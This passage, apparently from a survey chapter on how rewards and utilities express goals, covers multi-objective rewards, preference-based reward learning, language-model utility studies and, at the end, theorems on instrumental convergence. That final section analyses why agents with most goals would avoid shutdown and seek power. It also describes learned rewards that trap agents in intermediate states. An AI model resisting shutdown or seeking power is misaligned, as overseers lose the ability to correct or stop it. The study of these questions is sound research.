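This reply works for lexicographic priority, which always has a best policy of this kind in a finite environment, and for a modal task once the environment is known. It doesn't work for the risk-averse agent if the right choice depends on what it has already earned, or for the robot that should send each parcel north with probability 1/2. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any Markov reward, the optimal policies are those that choose among a set of optimal actions in each state, in any proportions. A reward therefore can't make equal probabilities the only optimal choice in rock, paper, scissors, though it can make all ways of playing equally good.

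Skalse and Abate want a reward to match the whole ranking of policies because training often misses the best one. That is a reason to care about more than the optimum, but not to require every comparison to be right. Among finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety reproduces lexicographic priority exactly. The theorem rules this out only because it includes policies that choose at random, whose safety scores can differ by arbitrarily little. A designer may not mind if the reward occasionally favours a delivery over a one-in-a-billion difference in safety. Skalse and Abate leave the question of how much is lost in such approximations to future work. For max-min the loss can be large, since the best policy under any weighted sum may give one village nothing.

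### The dispute over a single number

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They prefer one general formulation over separate treatments of multi-objective and risk-sensitive problems. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. They report that Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, put the view more strongly after a talk they gave in 2015, saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

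Part of their disagreement is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people and even build a company. This reminds Vamplew and colleagues of the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and they want the agent to have further objectives for safety, law and social norms. That is a reason to include these objectives in the reward, but a single reward can include them as a weighted sum.

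The technical arguments vary in strength. One is that some policies are not optimal for any weights. In the village example, plan B scores 4 for any weights that add up to 1, while the better of A and C scores at least 5. Someone who cares about the worse-served village on each particular day would still want B. A weighted sum cannot express that preference, but a single reward can if it uses a record of the day's deliveries.

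Vamplew and colleagues reply that a non-linear rule forces the designer to withhold all reward until the end of the episode, which slows learning. But the telescoping reward avoids this delay once the state contains the accumulated totals. Vamplew and colleagues are right that an agent with access to the totals could also use them more directly. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt faster when people's priorities change, and can explain what it gave up by choosing one action over another. These advantages in learning and communication don't show that a single number can't express the goal.

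The utility of averages is different. When the utility of each history is the number of parcels in the worse-served village, no reward computed from individual histories can make an agent prefer a coin toss between A and C to plan B. Changing the reward to favour A or C would not help, because the coin toss can never have a higher expected reward than both. A defender of single rewards has to argue that such preferences are mistaken because they violate independence. Silver and colleagues are right about weighted combinations, but people can want something else, as Vamplew and colleagues argue. The remaining question is whether rationality requires independence, and no theorem about rewards can settle it.

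### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms (ways of specifying an objective). One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. For all 289 ordered pairs, the researchers determine whether the first formalism is at least as expressive as the second. The table shows some of the formalisms and a limit of each.

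| Formalism | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Reward machines | One that jumps when a policy changes slightly, as when any chance of choosing $b$ at each step ruins the goal "always choose $a$" |
| Long-run average reward | One that depends on what happens only in the first few steps |
| A utility function over histories | One that favours making an event at least 50% likely but is indifferent to any further increase |
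| Any numerical function of several expected totals | Lexicographic priority |
| Any ordering of gambles over histories | One that separates policies which differ only in states they never reach |
| Any numerical function of policies | Lexicographic priority |

Reward machines, long-run averages and linear temporal logic can each express rankings that the other two cannot, so the formalisms cannot all be ranked from least to most expressive. An ordering of gambles over histories can express lexicographic priority, which no numerical function of policies can. But it cannot distinguish policies that differ only in what they would do in states they never reach, and a numerical function can. An arbitrary ordering of policies can express everything in the table, because it just lists the desired ranking.

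Some of the equivalences depend on impractical constructions. For example, a non-linear function of a single discounted return is as expressive as any utility function over histories. The proof chooses rewards that give every history a different return, so the function can recover the entire history from the return's digits, but a real computer can't store enough digits for this. Another equivalence needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 rewards for ten states and four actions. The comparison also covers only policies that depend solely on the current state, and it doesn't consider how hard each objective is to optimise. Modal tasks don't appear as a separate class because the comparison considers one environment at a time.

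Subramani and colleagues ask whether formalisms more expressive than utility functions over histories offer much benefit. When an environment has finitely many possible histories, any ordering of gambles that such a utility function cannot represent must violate continuity or independence. If rational preferences must satisfy both axioms, the more expressive formalisms add only objectives that a rational agent would not have.

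### Learning with general utilities

Much recent work on objectives beyond additive reward uses general utilities, which are functions $f(\rho^\pi)$ of a policy's expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. A linear $f$ gives an ordinary Markov reward. A non-linear $f$ can express goals such as spreading visits evenly, imitating an expert's visits or staying within a limit.

In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) train an agent on recorded data before anyone has chosen an objective. Earlier such methods learn a family of mostly deterministic policies, one for each possible reward. The new method rewards randomness to varying degrees during training, so its family also includes policies that choose actions partly at random. Once given an objective, the agent samples 1,024 policies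 from the family, estimates how often each would visit different states, and picks the one with the highest utility.

In a simple test environment, both methods scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards when they used the more accurate of two ways to estimate visits. When the goal was to spread visits evenly, the new method scored 0.90 and the older one 0.37. On a task with a constraint, the scores were 0.65 and 0.00, but the new method's results varied widely over only three runs. The new method also did better on most non-linear objectives with simulated walking robots. Bagatella and colleagues prove that the family contains a nearly optimal policy for every differentiable utility, but the proof assumes exact training and, in practice, representations of unlimited size. It also does not guarantee that the search will find that policy.

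Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem of a designer getting the utility function slightly wrong. Their agent trains against the worst utility function in a set around the designer's guess. They tested this on safety training for a language model and on exploration, and the algorithms converged as the theory predicts. In general, though, the theory guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy stop helping, which may be far from the best policy. The designer must also know roughly how large the error in the utility function could be.

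General utilities cannot distinguish between policies that have the same expected visits, even if those policies produce very different histories. Suppose the village robot has ten parcels. It could toss a coin once and send them all to the same village, or toss a coin for each parcel. The expected number of parcels per village is five either way, so every general utility gives the two policies the same value. Someone who dislikes risk would prefer separate tosses, which rarely leave a village with nothing. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) explicitly uses the utility of the average visits over a whole population of episodes as its objective, rather than the expected utility of a few trials. This objective is suitable if the robot makes the same round every day, but not if it will make the round only once.

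## Inferring preferences from comparisons

Few people could write down the policies they find acceptable, as Alice did, but most can choose the better of two pieces of behaviour. Reward learning fits a reward function to many such choices and then trains an agent to maximise it. Fitting the function requires a formula that connects choices to rewards, and the usual formula assumes additivity.

### The standard formula

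Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this formula in 2017. A person compares two segments $h$ and $h'$, which are short sequences of states and actions, and chooses $h$ with probability

$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h} r - \sum_{h'} r\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the rewards in the two segments add up to 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and the person chooses the first segment 88% of the time. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) calls each sum a partial return because it covers only part of a history. The randomness is useful because the frequency of a choice shows how much better one segment is, as well as which is better. The learner looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

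Version B of the promise example shows how additivity can distort the fit. Suppose a person's choices follow the formula, with version B's utilities in place of the sums. They choose a kept promise (3) over a broken one (−4) 99.9% of the time, and delivering after silence (−1) over doing nothing after silence (0) 27% of the time. A Markov reward on the original states must predict the same frequency of delivery for both pairs, because the first day's reward cancels and only $r(D) - r(N)$ remains. If the learner sees the two pairs equally often, the best fit predicts the average, 63%, so $r(D) - r(N) \approx 0.55$. The fitted reward ranks delivering a parcel that nobody promised above doing nothing, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

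Adding the promise bit to the state would let the learner fit both answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend reward machines and temporal logics for preferences that extend over time. They also object that the formula treats mistakes as random noise, because people make systematic mistakes. For example, the framing of a question can change their answer.

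The formula also assumes that people can compare any two segments. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, consider someone who can't choose between a faster drive and a safer one. Researchers commonly discard such comparisons. Drago and colleagues instead let people answer "incomparable", and they fit several rewards at once. This makes the fitting harder. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no formula that behaves sensibly in extreme cases gives a convex problem, so a search may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

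### Judging a segment by where it leads

Another problem arises even for people whose goals are sums of rewards, because a segment usually stops before the history does and people care about what will happen next. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, with numbers added here, a robot in a corridor gets 10 for reaching a treasure and loses 1 for every step. The robot starts one step from the left end of the corridor and four steps from the treasure at the right end. In segment A it takes one step left, and in segment B it takes two steps right. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so the standard formula predicts that 73% of choices will favour A, although A leads away from the treasure.

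Two other scores take the future into account:

| Score | Formula | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum r(s_t, a_t)$ | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum \big(Q_*(s_t, a_t) - V_*(s_t)\big)$ | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$ | 4 | 6 |

Here $V_*(s)$ is the best expected total reward from state $s$ onwards, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage, $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The robot's starting point has a value of $10 - 4 = 6$. A step left gives a reward of −1 and leaves the robot five steps from the treasure, where the value is 5, so its expected total is $-1 + 5 = 4$ and its advantage is $4 - 6 = -2$. The bootstrapped return adds $V(s_T)$, the value that the person places on the segment's last state $s_T$,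 which need not be accurate. Both scores predict that 88% of choices will favour B.

Real choices also seem to depend on the future. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret, or negated cumulative advantage, fitted people's choices better than partial return did. In an example from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), two segments both have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4. The standard formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either segment, while the regret formula favours the one with lower regret.

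Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return lead a learner to different conclusions when people have false beliefs. Suppose a person thinks that a robot leaving the left end of the corridor reappears at the right end, where the treasure is. For them, A has a bootstrapped return of 8 and B has 6, so they usually choose A. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage, and knows that the corridor ends in a wall, will attribute the choice to a large reward on the left. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits $r$ and $V$ separately, so it can attribute the mistake to $V$. Pairs of segments that end in the same state help it separate the two, because the final values cancel and a choice between a short and a long route reveals the penalty for each step.

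### When the reward separates goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove an "alignment theorem" for bootstrapped return, in a setting with finitely many states and actions. It has two conditions:

- A Markov reward function represents the person's preferences over gambles on endless histories. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when the difference between their expected discounted returns has a limit of at least 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.
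- The person judges segments by imagining how they continue. There is a policy and a set of transition probabilities such that the person prefers $h$ to $h'$ exactly when they prefer $h$ followed by this imagined future to $h'$ followed by it. In the imagined future, the starting state makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run.

Under these conditions, there is a pair of functions $(r, V)$ whose bootstrapped returns rank all segments as the person does. In every such pair, $r$ also ranks gambles over endless histories as the person does. This holds even if the imagined future is completely wrong, because false beliefs affect $V$ and change $r$ only by a constant.

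The first condition assumes that a Markov reward exists, which the earlier sections tested. The theorem therefore does not apply to a person with version B's preferences if we keep the original states. The condition also assumes that the person observes the states and has one fixed model of how the world works.

A simulation shows how much data the method may need. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They chose between segments of length three that ended in different states. After roughly 15,000 choices, the typical error in the fitted reward was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method recovered the same reward from both people. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped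 formula exactly, so the result is not evidence that real people follow it.

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return also succeeds if people choose by partial return, since it can set $V$ to zero. However, if people choose by cumulative advantage and are wrong about the environment, a learner with any of the three formulas can infer a misaligned reward. This is a serious possibility, given the evidence that people choose by regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to get people to choose as a given formula assumes.

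### Means treated as ends

When someone judges a segment by where it leads but the learner assumes they judged it by partial return, the fitted reward function assigns reward to useful intermediate steps as if they were valuable in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, shows how harmful this can be in an example with three states. A common state has reward 0, an intermediate state has reward −1, and a goal state has a large reward $M$. The agent can stay or move. Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$, while moving from the intermediate state always leads to the goal. From the goal, the agent returns to the common state. The person wants the highest long-run average reward.

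Take $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$. An agent that always moves spends 15/17 of its time in the common state and 1/17 in each of the others, for an average reward of $(20-1)/17 \approx 1.12$. The worst it can do is reach the intermediate state and stay there, for an average of −1. That state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Now let the fitted reward be a weighted average of true reward and value, with a weight $\beta$ on value:

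| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Fitted reward with $\beta = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The goal still has by far the highest fitted reward, but the agent can't visit it often. Always moving earns an average fitted reward of $(1.7 + 19.8)/17 \approx 1.26$, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1.7. An agent that maximises the fitted reward therefore stays there forever, which is the worst outcome for the person. With these numbers, the switch between always moving and staying happens when $\beta$ is about 0.13.

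The paper proves that any fixed $\beta$ above zero has this effect if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof in the extended version uses the bounds $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, so a $\beta$ of 1% would require an $M$ above 90,000. But a $\beta$ of 1% already traps the agent when $M$ is only 120 and $\epsilon = 1/1000$.

Standard reward learning can produce a much larger error than that. Suppose people compare two steps from the same state and judge each by the value of the state it leads to. The standard formula treats this value as the reward of that state, so with unlimited data the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, and $\beta$ is 1. With $\epsilon = 1/15$, the agent gets stuck for any $M$ above about 1.08. If people compare longer segments, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

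The trap comes from rewarding the *level* of value at every step, whereas Armstrong's construction rewards *changes* in value, which telescope. If these changes were added to the true reward, the agent would get a bonus for reaching the intermediate state, get nothing more for staying there, and lose the bonus on returning to the common state, so its long-run average reward would stay the same.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never builds up to a cure. They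 caution that their theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and that real fitted rewards are unlikely to be exact weighted averages of reward and value.

### How people judge whole episodes

People who see complete episodes don't have to guess what comes next. If two segments start in the same state, have no randomness and run to the end of the episode, the regret formula reduces to partial return, and so does the bootstrapped formula when the final state has no further value. Using any of the three formulas then means assuming that people judge an episode by adding up the value of its moments. Psychologists have tested a version of this assumption on painful experiences.

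Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, had people hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most still found painful. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, nearly 70% chose the longer one, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013). If every painful moment counts as a negative amount, adding up the moments always ranks the longer trial as worse.

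Kahneman and Fredrickson explain this with the peak-end rule, by which people remember an experience by its most intense moment and its last one. *From Experience to Memory* describes an early test in which people moved a slider to report their feelings during short film clips. A weighted average of the peak and the end best predicted their overall ratings. For the cold water, suppose pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and 5 for the last half-minute. The extra half-minute raises the total pain, summed over seconds, from 480 to 630, but lowers the average of peak and end from 8 to 6.5.

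*Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) found a smaller effect in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short extra time at the end of the procedure. These patients ranked the procedure 4.1 on average among eight unpleasant experiences, where 8 was the worst, compared with 4.6 for the other patients. Those who had the extra time were also slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy (odds ratio 1.41).

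Later work supports the rule but limits its scope. The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. But *Mental effort and discomfort*, which used a demanding mental task, found that average ratings also predicted people's memories, while total ratings did not. A simple average would also explain the cold-water choice, since the average falls from 8 to 7 in the example above. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of ordinary days in three national samples, in which the duration-weighted average was the best predictor and people largely ignored endings. This result is compatible with a sum, because averages and sums rank episodes of equal length in the same order.

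These studies rule out adding up momentary pain, but not every additive reward. A reward that counts relief as a gain could favour the longer trial. The peak-end score itself becomes additive if the state records the worst moment so far and the current one, and the reward is the change in the score. With a 70% preference for the longer trial, the standard formula gives the extra half-minute a reward of about 0.8. A learner without this record of past pain could attach that reward to the mildly painful water, and an agent maximising it would then keep people's hands there for as long as possible.

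The participants may also have misremembered the trials. According to Mind Hacks, they described the longer trial as less painful overall, and some thought it took less time. Their choices therefore don't show that they would want more pain if they remembered both trials accurately. Anyone who learns rewards from such judgements has to decide whether to optimize for people's experiences or their memories of them.

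### Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers now put similar questions to language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two implied states of the world they would prefer. In the formula they fitted, each outcome's utility varies at random around an average. If outcomes $x$ and $y$ have average utilities $m_x$ and $m_y$ and variances $v_x$ and $v_y$, a model chooses $x$ with probability

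$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so equal averages give a probability of 50%. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models grew.

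Other researchers doubt that one utility function is enough. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models with a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any single utility function with independent noise of the same kind for every item meets this condition, but the models violated it more than such noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted choices better than a single one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several perspectives with different values. But the violations also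 appeared when models compared the populations of cities, where values are irrelevant, so some violations may reflect unreliable knowledge.

The inferred preferences can also depend on how the options are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that adding a clearly inferior option routinely changed the odds between the original two. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether 30 models made the same choice between sooner and later rewards when the options swapped places. For most model families, order had the strongest effect at particular time horizons, which were 20 to 50 years for Claude models. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders so that this bias doesn't favour either outcome, but averaging can make a choice based only on position look like indifference.

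A good fit also doesn't show that a model will work towards the outcomes it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since they preferred the work of models told directly to try hard 76.8% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, but naming an option takes no extra effort.

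These tests use short descriptions that leave most of the world unspecified. A model might choose the parrot because it values parrots, or because it expects a parrot to make someone happy. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the utility of outcomes from the value of actions, which also depends on predictions about their consequences. Utilities fitted to short descriptions can mix the two, just as fitted rewards can mix ends with means.

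Two of the experiments in *Utility Engineering* involve time, but neither tests additivity. The first used 20 small processes in which a starting state leads to one of two final states with given probabilities. In larger models, the utility of the starting state was closer to the expected value of a reward at the end. The processes had no rewards along the way, so there were no separate rewards to add. The second experiment offered \$1,000 now or a different amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For larger models, a hyperbolic curve, with weight $1/(1+kn)$ after $n$ months, fitted better than a fixed discount factor. If $k = 0.2$, \$1,000 now is worth more than \$1,100 next month, but \$1,100 in 13 months is worth more than \$1,000 in 12. No fixed discount factor allows this reversal, but a sum with different weights for different dates does. Since every option contained only one payment,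 the answers can't show whether the value of two payments is the sum of their separate values.

Mazeika and colleagues already ask models about gambles, and comparing two gambles based on the promise example would test additivity directly. The first is a coin toss between a kept promise and silence without a delivery. The second is a coin toss between a broken promise and an unpromised delivery. Both tosses give the same chance of promising on the first day and of delivering on the second. A model whose utility is a sum of rewards for each day's action must therefore be indifferent between them, whatever weights it gives to the two days. With the utilities of version A, the first toss is worth 1.5 and the second −1.5.

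## Rechecking the argument that AI systems will seek power

An agent that has shut down can't deliver parcels or collect cans, so an agent with almost any goal seems to have a reason to keep running. It also seems to have a reason to gather money, information and computing power, which help with almost any goal. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, made prominent by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Later writers have grouped most of these useful means as power, and they worry that a capable AI agent would take power from people to serve its own goals.

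The thesis is about "most" goals, so whether it holds depends on what counts as a goal. A goal could be a reward for each state, a utility function over what the agent observes, or a utility function over everything it does and observes. These three definitions give three different answers.

### Counting goals by rearranging their values

Alex Turner and several co-authors take a single utility function, rearrange its values among the outcomes in every possible way, and count the versions that favour each choice. They do this because there are infinitely many utility functions, so they can't just count the ones that favour staying in operation.

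*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can turn left and die to a ghost, or turn right and finish with either an apple or a cherry. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order gives six utility functions. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so 2/3 of the functions favour turning right. Any three different numbers would give the same fraction.

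The general argument compares one outcome on one side with $n$ outcomes on the other. If an assignment of values makes the single outcome strictly best, swapping its value with that of any of the $n$ others gives a new assignment that favours the larger side. There are $n$ such swaps, and each new assignment comes from only one original, because we can undo the swap. Assignments that strictly favour the larger side therefore outnumber those that strictly favour the single outcome by at least $n$ to 1, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of all assignments rank the larger side at least as high as the smaller one.

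Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any "retargetable" way of making decisions, not just maximising utility. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if suitable swaps of the values redirect the choice to the larger side. An agent that always seeks the *worst* outcome, for example, also ends up with a fruit in four of the six versions. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that runs into the ghost regardless of the values, because that agent isn't retargetable.

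Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already proved results of this kind for Markov decision processes with rewards on states. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best return the agent can get from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the average is over a range of reward functions. The definition subtracts the reward for starting in $s$, since the agent can't change that, and the fraction in front turns the return into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

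Their main results compare two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If one part contains a copy of the other, with the states relabelled, then for every discount factor, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour entering the larger part as favour entering the smaller one. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, and a copy of that is easy to find elsewhere.

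### One lamp, three counts

In an invented example, an agent first chooses to shut down or stay on. At each of the next three steps, it presses "light" or "dark". If it stayed on, it then sees a lit or dark lamp, matching the button. If it shut down, the buttons do nothing and the screen stays blank.

The first case is utilities over observation histories. Staying on makes eight sequences of lit and dark observations possible, while shutting down leads only to three blank screens. If all nine histories have different utilities, the blank history is best in 1/9 of the rearrangements of these utilities, so staying on is better in the other 8/9.

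Now suppose the goal is a sum of rewards for the states "lit", "dark" and "blank". The agent can still produce all eight lamp sequences, but six of them mix "lit" and "dark", and a mixture never earns more than staying in the better of the two throughout. The agent therefore only needs to compare the three rewards. Two of them require staying on, so 2/3 of the rearrangements favour staying on.

In the final case, the utility depends on actions as well as observations. Pressing "light, dark, light" after shutdown changes nothing in the world, but it produces a different history from pressing "dark" three times. There are eight possible histories after shutting down and eight after staying on, and exactly half of the rearrangements favour staying on.

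| What the goal gives values to | Options if it stays on | Options if it shuts down | Share favouring staying on | Share with 50 steps instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 8 | 1 | 8/9 | All but about one in $10^{15}$ |
| States, with rewards added up | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Action-observation histories | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For an agent that flips the pixels of an image, Turner also found that instrumental convergence is strong for utilities over observation histories, moderate for rewards on states and absent for utilities over action-observation histories. Turner inferred that giving AIXI a random utility function over observations might be far more dangerous than giving an ideal reinforcement learner a random reward function. An agent with a random utility function over actions and observations would appear to twitch at random.

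The result is thus weaker for rewards on states than for observation histories, because adding up rewards makes most sequences redundant. The result doesn't hold for action-observation histories, but it does for rewards on states because they ignore button presses that have no effect. Additivity alone wouldn't produce it. For example, a reward of 1 for every press of "light" is additive and Markov, but the agent can earn it just as well after shutdown, so it has no reason to stay on.

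The difference matters because earlier sections added memory to the state whenever a Markov reward could not represent a preference. If the state includes a log of all past actions, the possibilities after shutdown have the same shape as those after staying on, and the share of goals that favour staying on returns to one half. Rewriting an agent's goal in this way doesn't change its choices, but it does change the share of "similar" goals that favour staying on. The share therefore describes the set of goals that somebody chose to count, and isn't a property of the agent.

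### Which goals could training produce?

Designers reward features such as points scored or parcels delivered, rather than setting the reward of each state independently. Rearranging the values of individual states usually gives a goal that no designer would write down. Turner raised this problem and showed that the counting argument also applies to the weights of features, provided that the rearranged weights are plausible.

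The choice of features can raise or lower the number of reward functions that favour staying on. Suppose the lamp agent's reward is a weight times the number of lit steps. With a positive weight, it stays on. With a negative weight, it is indifferent between keeping the lamp dark and shutting down. No weight makes shutting down strictly better. If the feature is instead the electricity the agent uses, and staying on always uses some, every negative weight favours shutting down. Turner gives a similar example from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. An agent with positive weights on resources learns to gather them and stay alive, while one with only negative weights learns to get rid of everything it has and is then indifferent to losing.

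Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted claims about "most" utility functions more generally. Suppose an agent takes a good share of its actions at random. Any simple utility function will eventually fail to fit its behaviour, so only an extremely complicated one can describe it as a maximiser. Very simple and aimless agents can therefore correspond to utility functions of any complexity. Turner shared the intuition that sampling utilities uniformly over histories of the universe might produce no instrumental convergence, and claimed instrumental convergence only for reward functions. When rewards add up, an agent can often earn the same reward repeatedly, so it has a reason to protect whatever lets it do so. Turner also suggested that power-seeking might return if simple utility functions were given more weight than complicated ones. The lamp example supports Turner's intuition about histories,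 since instrumental convergence disappears when every complete history of actions and observations can have any value.

Ngo replied that even reward functions were the wrong thing to count. An intelligent planner with no goals might well become power-seeking if trained on a random reward, but a network with random initial parameters would more likely get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. The goals that networks learn may also differ greatly from the rewards that trained them. For example, training might easily produce agents that follow rules and rarely produce agents that plan for outcomes. Ngo also thought that optimal policies were a misleading subject, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and amounts to a cheat sheet rather than intelligence.

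Turner defended the idealisation at the time, comparing it to physicists starting with a spherical cow and then adding the differences that matter. An agent need not be optimal to notice that staying on helps with most goals. Turner later changed position and said that Ngo had been right about optimal policies. On this later view, the theorems are informative about utility functions that an agent uses in its own planning, but treating the reward function as the trained agent's goal is a serious mistake. Turner and Tadepalli include the same warning in a footnote. Reward determines how training adjusts the network, but it doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those in training.

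Their theorem can still apply despite this warning, because it can treat the whole training process as the decision-maker. The process takes a reward function and produces a policy. If changing the rewards reliably redirects the behaviour, the count applies whatever goals the network has inside, if it has any. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people can direct a useful method at many tasks. This is a plausible reply to Ngo, but the count covers the rewards that developers *could* supply, and developers who avoid the dangerous ones are not choosing at random.

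### Arbitrary utilities over final outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney drops the assumption of additive rewards. He argues that earlier theorems give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations, because they assume either a discounted sum of rewards or a very particular environment. In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and may assign any utilities to the final outcomes.

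To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike and give every region of possible utility functions some probability. It must also give probability zero to complete indifference between outcomes. Nothing else about it is fixed. He then compares positions in the tree by the gambles an agent can bring about from each, and defines more power in four ways:

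| A position gives more power than another if it offers | The random agent, choosing between the two, is |
|---|---|
| every gamble that the other offers, and others besides | more likely to choose it |
| every gamble that the other offers, and every small change to any of them | almost certain to choose it |
| a relabelled copy of the other's gambles, and others besides | at least as likely to choose it |
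| a relabelled copy of the other's gambles, and every small change to any of them | more likely to choose it |

Survival gives an agent more power, by the definition in the top row, if the agent could stay alive, do nothing, and face the same gamble as if it had died. Free information never reduces power in this sense, because the agent can ignore it. Because of the near-certainty in the second row, the agent will also accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position. The top row doesn't apply to the lamp example, because no button produces a blank screen. Staying on does include everything that shutting down offers, but only after relabelling.

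Relabelling weakens the result. In an example from the paper, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two gambles, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper gamble into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper gamble plus one more gamble. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 always goes up, and one with the opposite preference always goes down. A random agent is therefore equally likely to do either, and the extra gamble benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

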